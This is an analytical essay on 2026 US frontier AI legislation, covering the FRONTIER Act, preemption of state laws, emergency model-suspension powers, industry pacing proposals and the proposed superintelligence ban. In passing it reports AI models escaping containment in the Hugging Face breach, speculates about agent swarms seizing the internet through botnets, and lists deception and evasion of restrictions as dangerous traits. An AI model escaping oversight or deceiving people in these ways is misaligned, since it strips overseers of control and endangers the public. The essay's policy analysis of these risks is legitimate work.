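In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove this moratorium. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

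Supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal those laws. The office of Representative Ted Lieu replied that "only Congress can establish" a national framework that overrides the states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

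On 20 March 2026, the White House announced seven priorities for Congress, including preempting "cumbersome" state laws (Manatt, *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*). It argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*), but it would have let them enforce general child-protection laws.

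When a bill with real safety rules finally appeared, advocates could reasonably suspect that its purpose was preemption and that the safety rules were a concession to get it passed. Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium and, by Bullock's account, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that she joined him because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

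### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), they wrote that it "isn't a final product" and asked for comments.

Its safety rules covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Roll Call reported that such a company would have had to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. It would also have had to hire a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organisation, to examine it twice a year. The auditor would have judged whether the company's framework was adequate and whether the company obeyed the rules, which no state required. A company that broke the rules could have owed up to $1 million a day.

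The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, would have licensed the auditors. The draft would also have established CAISI in law for the first time, given it $100 million a year for three years, and let it pay technical experts more than ordinary civil servants earn. It would have moved CAISI out of the government's standards institute, which does not regulate anyone.

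In exchange, states would have been barred for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules.

CAISI's powers would also have ended three years after enactment. If Congress had renewed nothing, the states would have regained their authority at about the same time.

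### Bullock's case for the federal rules

Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed so far, but that Congress should not pass it as written. The argument in its favour starts with the Commerce Department's June order on Anthropic's Fable model, which came shortly after the draft. Whether or not that order was wise, the government had been caught by surprise and had improvised with export-control law. Bullock expected more such improvisation by security agencies, case by case, unless Congress wrote a procedure.

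The most important part of the argument is that the federal government must start building the capacity to regulate AI before it knows which rules it will need. AI might create extremely serious national security risks within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, somebody will have to regulate it closely, and only the federal government has the money, expertise and constitutional authority. But an agency cannot learn to do this work in "a matter of days or even months". In *Radical Optionality*, Bullock and Winter had estimated that it would take years. An agency has to recruit people who can tell a good test of a model from a poor one. It also has to write rules, defend them in court, and find out how companies get around them.

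This is a reason to want even a weak federal law, since officials would learn from administering it. The argument assumes that they will try, and Bullock conceded that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had generally seemed sceptical of AI safety concerns and might not make the work a priority. Even then, a later administration that was more worried about AI would already have the legal powers. But the draft limits CAISI's powers to three years, so if the office takes years to become competent, it might lose them just as it learns to use them well.

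Bullock also argued that federal agencies could make audits effective where Illinois could not. The Illinois law requires auditors to be competent and follow accepted standards, but it does not explicitly empower any state agency to define those requirements. The company pays the auditor, so auditors will compete to be the least troublesome. CAISI could have set minimum standards for audits, written rules on conflicts of interest and taken away the licences of auditors who broke them.

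The same power would have let the Commerce Department set a "minimum quality" for published frameworks. Bullock thought that xAI's framework satisfied SB 53 even though it was brief and general, and that California had no realistic way to demand a better one.

Bullock found two serious gaps in these rules. The draft protected employees who reported a violation of federal law, but not those who reported a grave danger that broke no law. It also left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate. CAISI could have fined a company for refusing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. Trahan's office indicated it might fix both problems.

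### Bullock's case against the preemption

How much state law would be given up in exchange for these rules depended on what "specifically regulating" means. No existing federal preemption law uses the phrase. Bullock expected judges to look at what a state law does, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing.

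A state law that forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm might fail in the same way. The law is about a product, but if a company can comply only by retraining the model, a judge might decide that it regulates development. Bullock was unsure about laws of this kind, but he was nearly certain that the draft would displace a Texas law against developing AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material and a California law on disclosing training data.

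He worried more about laws that states had not yet written. Legislators had meant SB 53 and its successors as foundations for later laws. As AI systems became more capable and their dangers harder to deny, states would probably pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that were politically impossible in 2026, and the draft would have blocked them. Since Congress finds it much harder to pass laws than states do, the country might then be left with an inadequate framework indefinitely.

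"Indefinitely" is a strong word for a three-year restriction, but Congress could have extended the restriction, and companies that had operated for three years without state rules would have lobbied hard for that. Three years is also a long time if dangerous systems might arrive within two years.

Bullock therefore called the draft "net-negative as written". He said it would be "a very reasonable compromise" if Congress took over audits, transparency and incident reporting, and displaced only state laws about catastrophic risk on those three subjects. With that change, he predicted, an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support the bill or stop opposing it.

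### Advocates who refused the draft

Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake". The draft would replace the minimum requirements set by state law with a federal maximum. States had stepped in for two decades while Congress stalled. ARI had begun running advertisements against preemption in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, days before the draft came out.

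Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, and he defended its use of licensed auditors. He still opposed the draft because a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft did well by that test on audits but badly on incident reports, where its 15-day deadline was five times as long as New York's.

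Public Citizen, a consumer group, doubted that anyone would enforce the federal rules. J.B. Branch, its technology policy counsel, told the Washington Examiner that the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal workers to pursue violations (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). He feared that states would give up their powers to an agency with too few staff to take over the states' work. Bullock hoped that the law would lead the government to hire such staff, and the draft did include money for CAISI.

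The leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions also rejected the draft with a "hard no", calling it a giveaway to the industry. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". A commission of House Democrats, co-led by Lieu, said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock asked in reply which bill did, since most federal proposals at the time would have done far less.

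### What changed in seven weeks

Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced a much shorter bill on 23 July. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, kept the draft's rules for frontier developers and dropped its sections on education, jobs and research.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | Any that specifically regulate AI development | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
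| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| Audits | Licensed auditor twice a year for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; for the very largest, also a licensed auditor's report at least every six months |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Emergency powers | None | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model's development, release or internal use |
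| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report violations | No protection |
| Federal money | $100 million a year for CAISI | None, apart from registration fees |

The bill sorts developers by size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report incidents and publish a report with each release, even if they have no revenue. A "large" developer, which has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, must also publish a framework and hire an auditor. The thresholds for "very large" developers are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Daniel Parshall, who founded the Canary Institute for AI Policy, estimates in *Congress moves at tech pace* that about five companies qualify.

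Parshall had complained that under the June draft, a start-up with billions from investors but no sales would have had no obligations. The new bill mostly fixes this, although such a start-up still would not have to publish a framework. Officials may raise the thresholds but never lower them, which is an odd choice given how quickly SB 1047's cost threshold became outdated.

The incident reporting rule improved most. Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would require a report of any loss of control, however little harm it caused. Parshall reads this as covering every model that breaks out of its test environment. He also asks the sponsors to define "loss of control", since a company might claim it had lost control of some agents but never of the model.

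Officials could do little with a report, because the bill requires it to give only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and gives officials no power to demand documents. Parshall compares this with aviation, where one body collects confidential reports and another investigates crashes with the power to compel evidence. The government created a similar board for cybersecurity in 2022 but never put it into law, and the next administration dissolved it during an investigation.

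### A power to stop a model, with limits

A new emergency power lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that the Secretary decides presents an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It covers training and internal use as well as release. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary must make a new finding to renew it. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

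Every order must state the conditions for ending it. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, does not require this. The company can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. But the Secretary's department runs the hearing, and courts may review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaces it. A company could be offline for more than six weeks before a judge reviewed the evidence.

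No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model by citing imminent catastrophic risk. This would discourage another improvised order like the one against Fable, though an administration might still try export controls by citing another reason, such as espionage.

Advocates who want governments to halt AI development would gain only a little from the emergency power. It is the first power in these bills that expressly lets an official suspend training, but it applies to one developer at a time, for 90 days at a time, and only when a catastrophe is close. It could not pause the whole industry while researchers solved the alignment problem.

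### When the state laws would stop working

The new preemption clause is close to the one-for-one trade Bullock asked for. It covers three subjects and exempts general laws, laws protecting children and rules on how people use AI. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets.

The clause does not mention liability, a duty of care or a shutdown requirement, so a state could apparently still enact those parts of SB 1047, which Wiener left out of SB 53. A state could not set up a licensing system, because the clause forbids states to require outside "approval" before a developer trains or releases a model.

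The clause would take effect immediately and never expire, but the federal duties would begin later. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, California could no longer enforce its rules on frameworks or incident reports from that day. The federal reporting system might not open until the end of June, and no company would need a federal framework until January 2028. If the Commerce Department licensed the first auditor at the end of 2027, the largest companies could wait until the end of 2028 to hire one.

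ARI raised this problem in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, warning that the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop. The objection is strongest for frameworks and incident reports, which California already requires. It is weaker for audits, because Illinois requires none until 2028, when the federal compliance audits, which do not need a licensed auditor, would also have begun.

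Parshall noticed the worse possibility that a court might strike down the federal duties but leave the ban on state laws in place. This could happen if a technology trade group persuaded the court that forcing companies to publish safety reports violated their freedom of speech, because nothing in the bill makes the preemption depend on the federal duties. He thought adding one sentence to the bill would fix this.

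### Who decides whether a risky release is acceptable

ARI's most fundamental objection was that the bill "leaves the decision to release AI models that pose a serious threat" to their developers. The bill does not require anyone to approve a release. Its standard is whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

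In a hypothetical example, a company expects its new model to bring $50 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it will cause a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. If an auditor thinks the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can measure these figures well, and no sum of money obviously represents human extinction. The test also allows a company to offset dangers to people who never use the model with benefits to its customers.

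The largest developers' licensed auditors would also make this judgment. If an auditor finds the safeguards inadequate, the company has 14 days to say what it will do, and the auditor then has a week to say whether that is enough. Officials see the answer. But the bill does not expressly require the company to follow the auditor's advice, so one of the gaps that Bullock found in June is still partly open. Later regulations might close it. A company could also release several models between reports.

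The auditors have some reason to be strict, because they can lose their licences if a model they checked turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless they identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. However, nobody could sue them over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct, and the company still chooses which auditor to hire.

### Who praised the bill

Bullock's verdict changed completely with the FRONTIER Act, which he called "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he said it still had flaws and that passing it looked like "a pretty heavy lift". His statement appears in Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*, which collects praise for the bill and so doesn't show how many advocates disagreed.

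Even in that collection, most of the safety groups had reservations. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice, said the bill was "meaningfully better" than the draft but that important issues remained. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now called it the strongest federal frontier bill so far, but not perfect. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supported the bill, agreed that no federal proposal was stronger, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. ARI, which criticized the bill, asked for the same change.

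Public Knowledge, a consumer group, began supporting the bill after the sponsors narrowed its preemption, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised it as "light-touch", while Parshall was pleased that it had gained "new teeth". Both descriptions are fair, because the bill combines mild everyday duties with a strong emergency power.

Bullock's prediction about the safety community was partly right. Narrower preemption won several groups' support and led ARI to soften its tone, but ARI still would not endorse the bill.

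### Bargaining over a flawed draft

The revision suggests that advocates can reject a bad draft without losing the bill. In 2024, Wiener gave up much of SB 1047 to opponents who, apart from Anthropic, had never said what would satisfy them. In 2026, Bullock stated his conditions, the sponsors came close to meeting them, and he publicly changed his mind. Legislators have more reason to revise a bill if they can see that the changes will win them supporters.

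Outright opposition may also have helped. Unions, civil liberties groups and Democratic colleagues all attacked the preemption, and the sponsors might have ignored LawAI's lawyers if nobody else had complained. We can't separate the effects of the two kinds of pressure. Advocates also had an unusually easy opportunity, because the sponsors had asked for criticism and no vote was near. Opposing a finished bill on the day of a vote is much more likely to kill it.

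News also helped, though probably less than it seems. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Republican cosponsor Erin Houchin pointed to OpenAI's escaped models when the bill was introduced. But the bill's published text dates from the morning after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, so the sponsors must have written most of it earlier.

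Some of the revisions made the bill worse. The preemption became narrower, but permanent instead of lasting three years. An advocate who expects the greatest danger within three years should prefer the change, since states could keep legislating on everything else during that time. One who expects the danger to build for decades might have preferred the broader preemption, because states would have regained all of their power when it expired.

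The sponsors also dropped the whistleblower rules instead of strengthening them. Parshall, who had admired those rules more than Bullock did, pointed out that under the new bill an employee could be fired for reporting an incident to the government. The sponsors had introduced only the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department, which may explain the omission.

The lack of funding matters most for the capacity argument. The Commerce Secretary could appoint the new Under Secretary in charge without the Senate's approval, and the Under Secretary would start with no budget. Public Citizen's complaint about words on paper therefore applies better to the FRONTIER Act than to the draft it criticised. Congress could supply funds separately. In June the House Science Committee approved another Obernolte bill, which would put CAISI into law and authorise money for it, according to Roll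 Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### From a ceiling to a floor

The bill did not move quickly, despite its better text. The House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed no further action in September. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, wanted a committee to take it up that month and add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). No AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

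The terms of the trade changed in November 2026, as Democrats prepared to take control of the House. Lieu, whom they elected to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, had said in December 2025 that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard". He now said that he would reject a bill that barred states from going beyond federal standards, and he was drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would let them do so.

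Trahan shifted in the same direction on 19 November. Her new outline would let states keep laws more protective than the federal rules and would displace only weaker ones, "to create a federal floor". This would answer most of what Carson said in June and remove the danger that a federal law stops states from responding to a new threat.

Judges would still have to decide which laws are more protective. Suppose a state required incident reports within 24 hours but accepted much shorter reports than the Commerce Department did. A company could argue that the state law was weaker, and the state could argue the opposite. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by requiring courts to compare laws one duty at a time.

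A floor also takes away most of what the other side wanted from the deal. If Illinois can always add a stricter rule, developers do not get the single national standard that Obernolte and Trahan both promised in July. Republicans who supported the FRONTIER Act for that standard would need another reason to support it, perhaps the emergency power's limits on the president or relief from having to follow several weaker laws at once.

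By 30 November Trahan had not published the text of a bill with the new floor, as Broadband Breakfast reported, and the FRONTIER Act had not become law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

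## Autumn 2026: slowing development, banning superintelligence, and the Senate talks

The FRONTIER Act would let an official suspend one company's model when a catastrophe was close. On 28 July, five days after the bill's sponsors introduced it, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", a one-sentence statement asking for a way to slow the whole industry. Two days later, Notebookcheck found 1,293 names on the statement, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

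The signatories wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if it ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. This was a much milder request than the 2023 letter's call for an immediate pause, and OpenAI endorsed it as a company. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, argued for preparing early, because companies and governments that wait until they need to slow down may be unable to coordinate, or may have to use much worse methods. The improvised June order against Anthropic's models suggests what those methods might be.

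According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the obstacle was that no company could risk slowing down alone. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI nevertheless paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. The pause followed the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to stop, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do without an embarrassing accident.

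### Amodei's change of mind

In September Amodei called for slower progress. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares pausing then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Belrose had argued in 2023 that researchers need capable models to learn from. Amodei now thought they had such models, and that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

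He gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face breach, because a more capable swarm of agents with similar misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, or by September 2027 at the latest, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

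Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

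On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a federal law. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. But the law he proposes is much stricter than SB 53. A developer would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but only through a defined administrative process.

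In 2024 Anthropic had asked California to check little more than whether companies published and followed a safety protocol. In February 2026 it had withdrawn what most readers took for a promise to pause. Amodei now wanted a law to much the same effect, under which a company whose model reached certain capability thresholds could not proceed without matching improvements in safety and security. A law would solve one of the two problems Anthropic had cited to explain the withdrawal, because a company would no longer have to stop alone. The other problem would remain, because tests often fail to show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

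The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, wants to pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible. Yet Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports Amodei's risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators. He also supports the blocking power, though he expects contested judgments and "many huge problems" because nobody can yet measure the risks well. He thinks it is still better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own. People who disagree about whether to stop can therefore support most of the same bill.

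Amodei also wanted federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states could go further in most areas, and wanted companies to remain liable for harm even when they had obeyed the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points. He still considers Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate", and objects that a company racing to lead on safety also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

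### How much time the measures would buy

Anthropic acted on some of this at once by postponing its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

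The estimate comes from a computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of it. The forecasters use it to compare when AI would gain certain abilities with and without a given policy. Because the inputs are uncertain, the model produces a wide range of possible delays, and Lifland reports the middle one. The delay is small because only a training run waits. Anthropic's staff and AI models can keep looking for better methods during the six weeks, and the run that starts in January can use what they find, which makes up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

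Both men may be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic could lose much of its lead over a competitor in six weeks, while the delay hardly changes when somebody builds a dangerous system. The 2 to 3 days may also understate the benefit of the delay. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and if that work prevents a theft, the benefit won't appear in a forecast of when capabilities arrive.

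Amodei's proposed speed limit would do more. After training a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A regulator could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will test a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also estimates the effects, using the AI Futures Project's model.

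| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | About 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The first two columns of estimates are Lifland's and the last is Gould and Bostock's. The delay can exceed the waiting period because each new generation of models has its own waiting period. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is still modest because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse.

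Neither waiting period comes close to providing the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Lengthening the wait from 14 to 60 days delays superintelligence by another 89 days, or about 1.9 days for each added day of waiting. If that rate held, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of about six months. The agreement between the two sets of estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because both come from the same model.

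The real effect could be smaller. Lifland generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement, however small. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might improve its models in many small steps and argue that none was significant. An evaluator inside the company could notice this, but the law would have to define the baseline for measuring improvement.

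The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research. It also doubts that a slowdown in the United States alone could make the risk very small. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so even the extra year or two he wants could use up the whole lead. He would maintain export controls to slow China. Lifland thinks researchers need many years, which would probably require an agreement. He would pause first, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible. In July, the AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

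### OpenAI's limits on capability

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would need adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman said the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so the company was proposing conditions for continuing development.

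Pachocki suggested perplexity as one way to set the limits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, which falls to 5 if the probability rises to one in five. Developers would agree not to train models with a perplexity below some figure until researchers reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

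A perplexity limit has an advantage over the thresholds in safety frameworks because every model can be scored on the same set of texts. But a company could cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. Because it gives every Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, although it might be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. It may also sometimes be unclear whether a change in training methods is cheating.

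Larsen and colleagues worry more about what companies would do while obeying the limit. Companies could keep finding better training methods without using them, and capabilities might jump if the limit rose or a company broke it. A thief could also take the unused methods to a competitor. Belrose had made a similar objection to a long pause that left chip development alone. Today's pretrained models may also be good enough already for other kinds of training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build something smarter despite the limit.

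They would still welcome it, because even a temporary delay gives researchers time, and companies could correct a flawed standard once it existed. Larsen and colleagues briefly consider the substitution argument, that the standard might crowd out better measures, but think the value of having a first real standard would probably outweigh that risk. Someone would have to enforce the standard, and Pachocki did not say who.

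### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wanted the law to ban artificial superintelligence, while Altman wanted companies to approach it in stages. Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They released it on 23 September.

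*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, gives the bill's two definitions of superintelligence. One covers a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. The first definition is broader than most people's idea of superintelligence because it includes systems that only match human performance.

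The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" characteristics, meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. These include a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Del Schlangen, in the libertarian magazine Reason, also lists the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers, and the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

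In 2024 Greenblatt had also wanted a law to cover faster AI research and help with weapons, but he gave numbers for both, such as more than doubling the speed of research. The bill gives no such figure for "greatly". Schlangen points out that the sponsors had said today's models could hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Casar said it would not pause all AI. The bill might spare many ordinary systems, but it would probably outlaw the models that now earn frontier companies their money. The ban on possession could also apply to someone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of the traits.

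The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public, which amounts to licensing. The department would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. If Winter and Bullock are right that a capable agency takes years to build, the pause could last years.

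People who broke the prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Schlangen, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. An engineer who trained a model knowing that it might acquire a banned trait could risk prosecution even if nobody wanted the model to acquire it.

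### Who supported the ban and who did not

Some employees of frontier companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind (Associated Press, *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, Fortune, 2026). Scholz, speaking only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support shows that fear of superintelligence had spread inside the industry, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues agreed.

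Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for confronting the danger, but that Congress needed "a more measured approach". He had now rejected the Great American AI Act as too weak and this bill as too strong, while supporting the AI Kill Switch Act.

Gary Marcus, who had wanted Newsom to sign SB 1047, also opposed the ban. He accepted a temporary pause but not a permanent prohibition by the United States alone. An American ban would not protect Americans from superintelligence if another country built it first. Sanders and Casar would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban and use export controls in the meantime, but their domestic ban would not wait for an agreement. Casar acknowledged that some critics objected to this.

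Congress can repeal even a permanent ban, so in practice a ban differs from a pause in who has to persuade Congress. When a pause ends on a set date or condition, its supporters must win again to extend it, while under a permanent ban developers must show that the technology has become safe. People who expect developers to keep their influence in Washington therefore have a good reason to prefer the ban, but those who expect alignment research to succeed within a few years may worry that Congress would keep the ban even after it succeeds.

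The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement avoided this dispute by making its prohibition conditional, so a signatory could consistently oppose the Sanders–Casar bill. Lifland's position is also conditional, since he would resume development if China refused to negotiate. More people agree that the world should not build superintelligence soon than will support this bill.

### A ban on recursive self-improvement

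After the November elections, Casar proposed something narrower, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's help with research. Casar posted "Ban RSI" the next day. He later said in an interview that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority for the new Congress and might win Republican votes, Schlangen reports.

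Unlike the larger bill, such a bill would need no cabinet department and would leave companies free to sell most of what they have already built. It would also target the development that worries people as different as Amodei and the AI Futures Project. But when the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

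It would be hard to define which uses of AI in AI research to ban. Amodei describes a range. At one end, companies have for years used AI to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code for filtering data. At the other, a model might build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to do this. A ban on all AI help with AI research would stop much of the industry's ordinary work, while a company could comply with a ban on research with no human involvement by having an employee approve every step without reading it.

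Casar's ban and Amodei's waiting period could fit into one law. Companies could use AI models in their research, but a substantially better model would be subject to the waiting period, and no model could train a successor until people who understood the plan had approved it. Inspectors would need to see what the models were doing inside the company, so the law would depend on embedded evaluators or something like them. The law would be moderate in that development would continue, but it would restrict companies more than any law they have faced so far. Advocates who want a complete halt could later use the same inspectors to enforce one.

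### The Senate draft and the White House accord

The Senate had been discussing a different compromise. In September John Thune, the Republican majority leader, worked with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a draft that would have imposed a duty of care and let the government block dangerous releases, in exchange for overriding state laws. Wiener had given up a duty of care to get SB 53 passed, and even SB 1047 would not have let an official block a release. Some advocates might have accepted a good deal of preemption to get both provisions.

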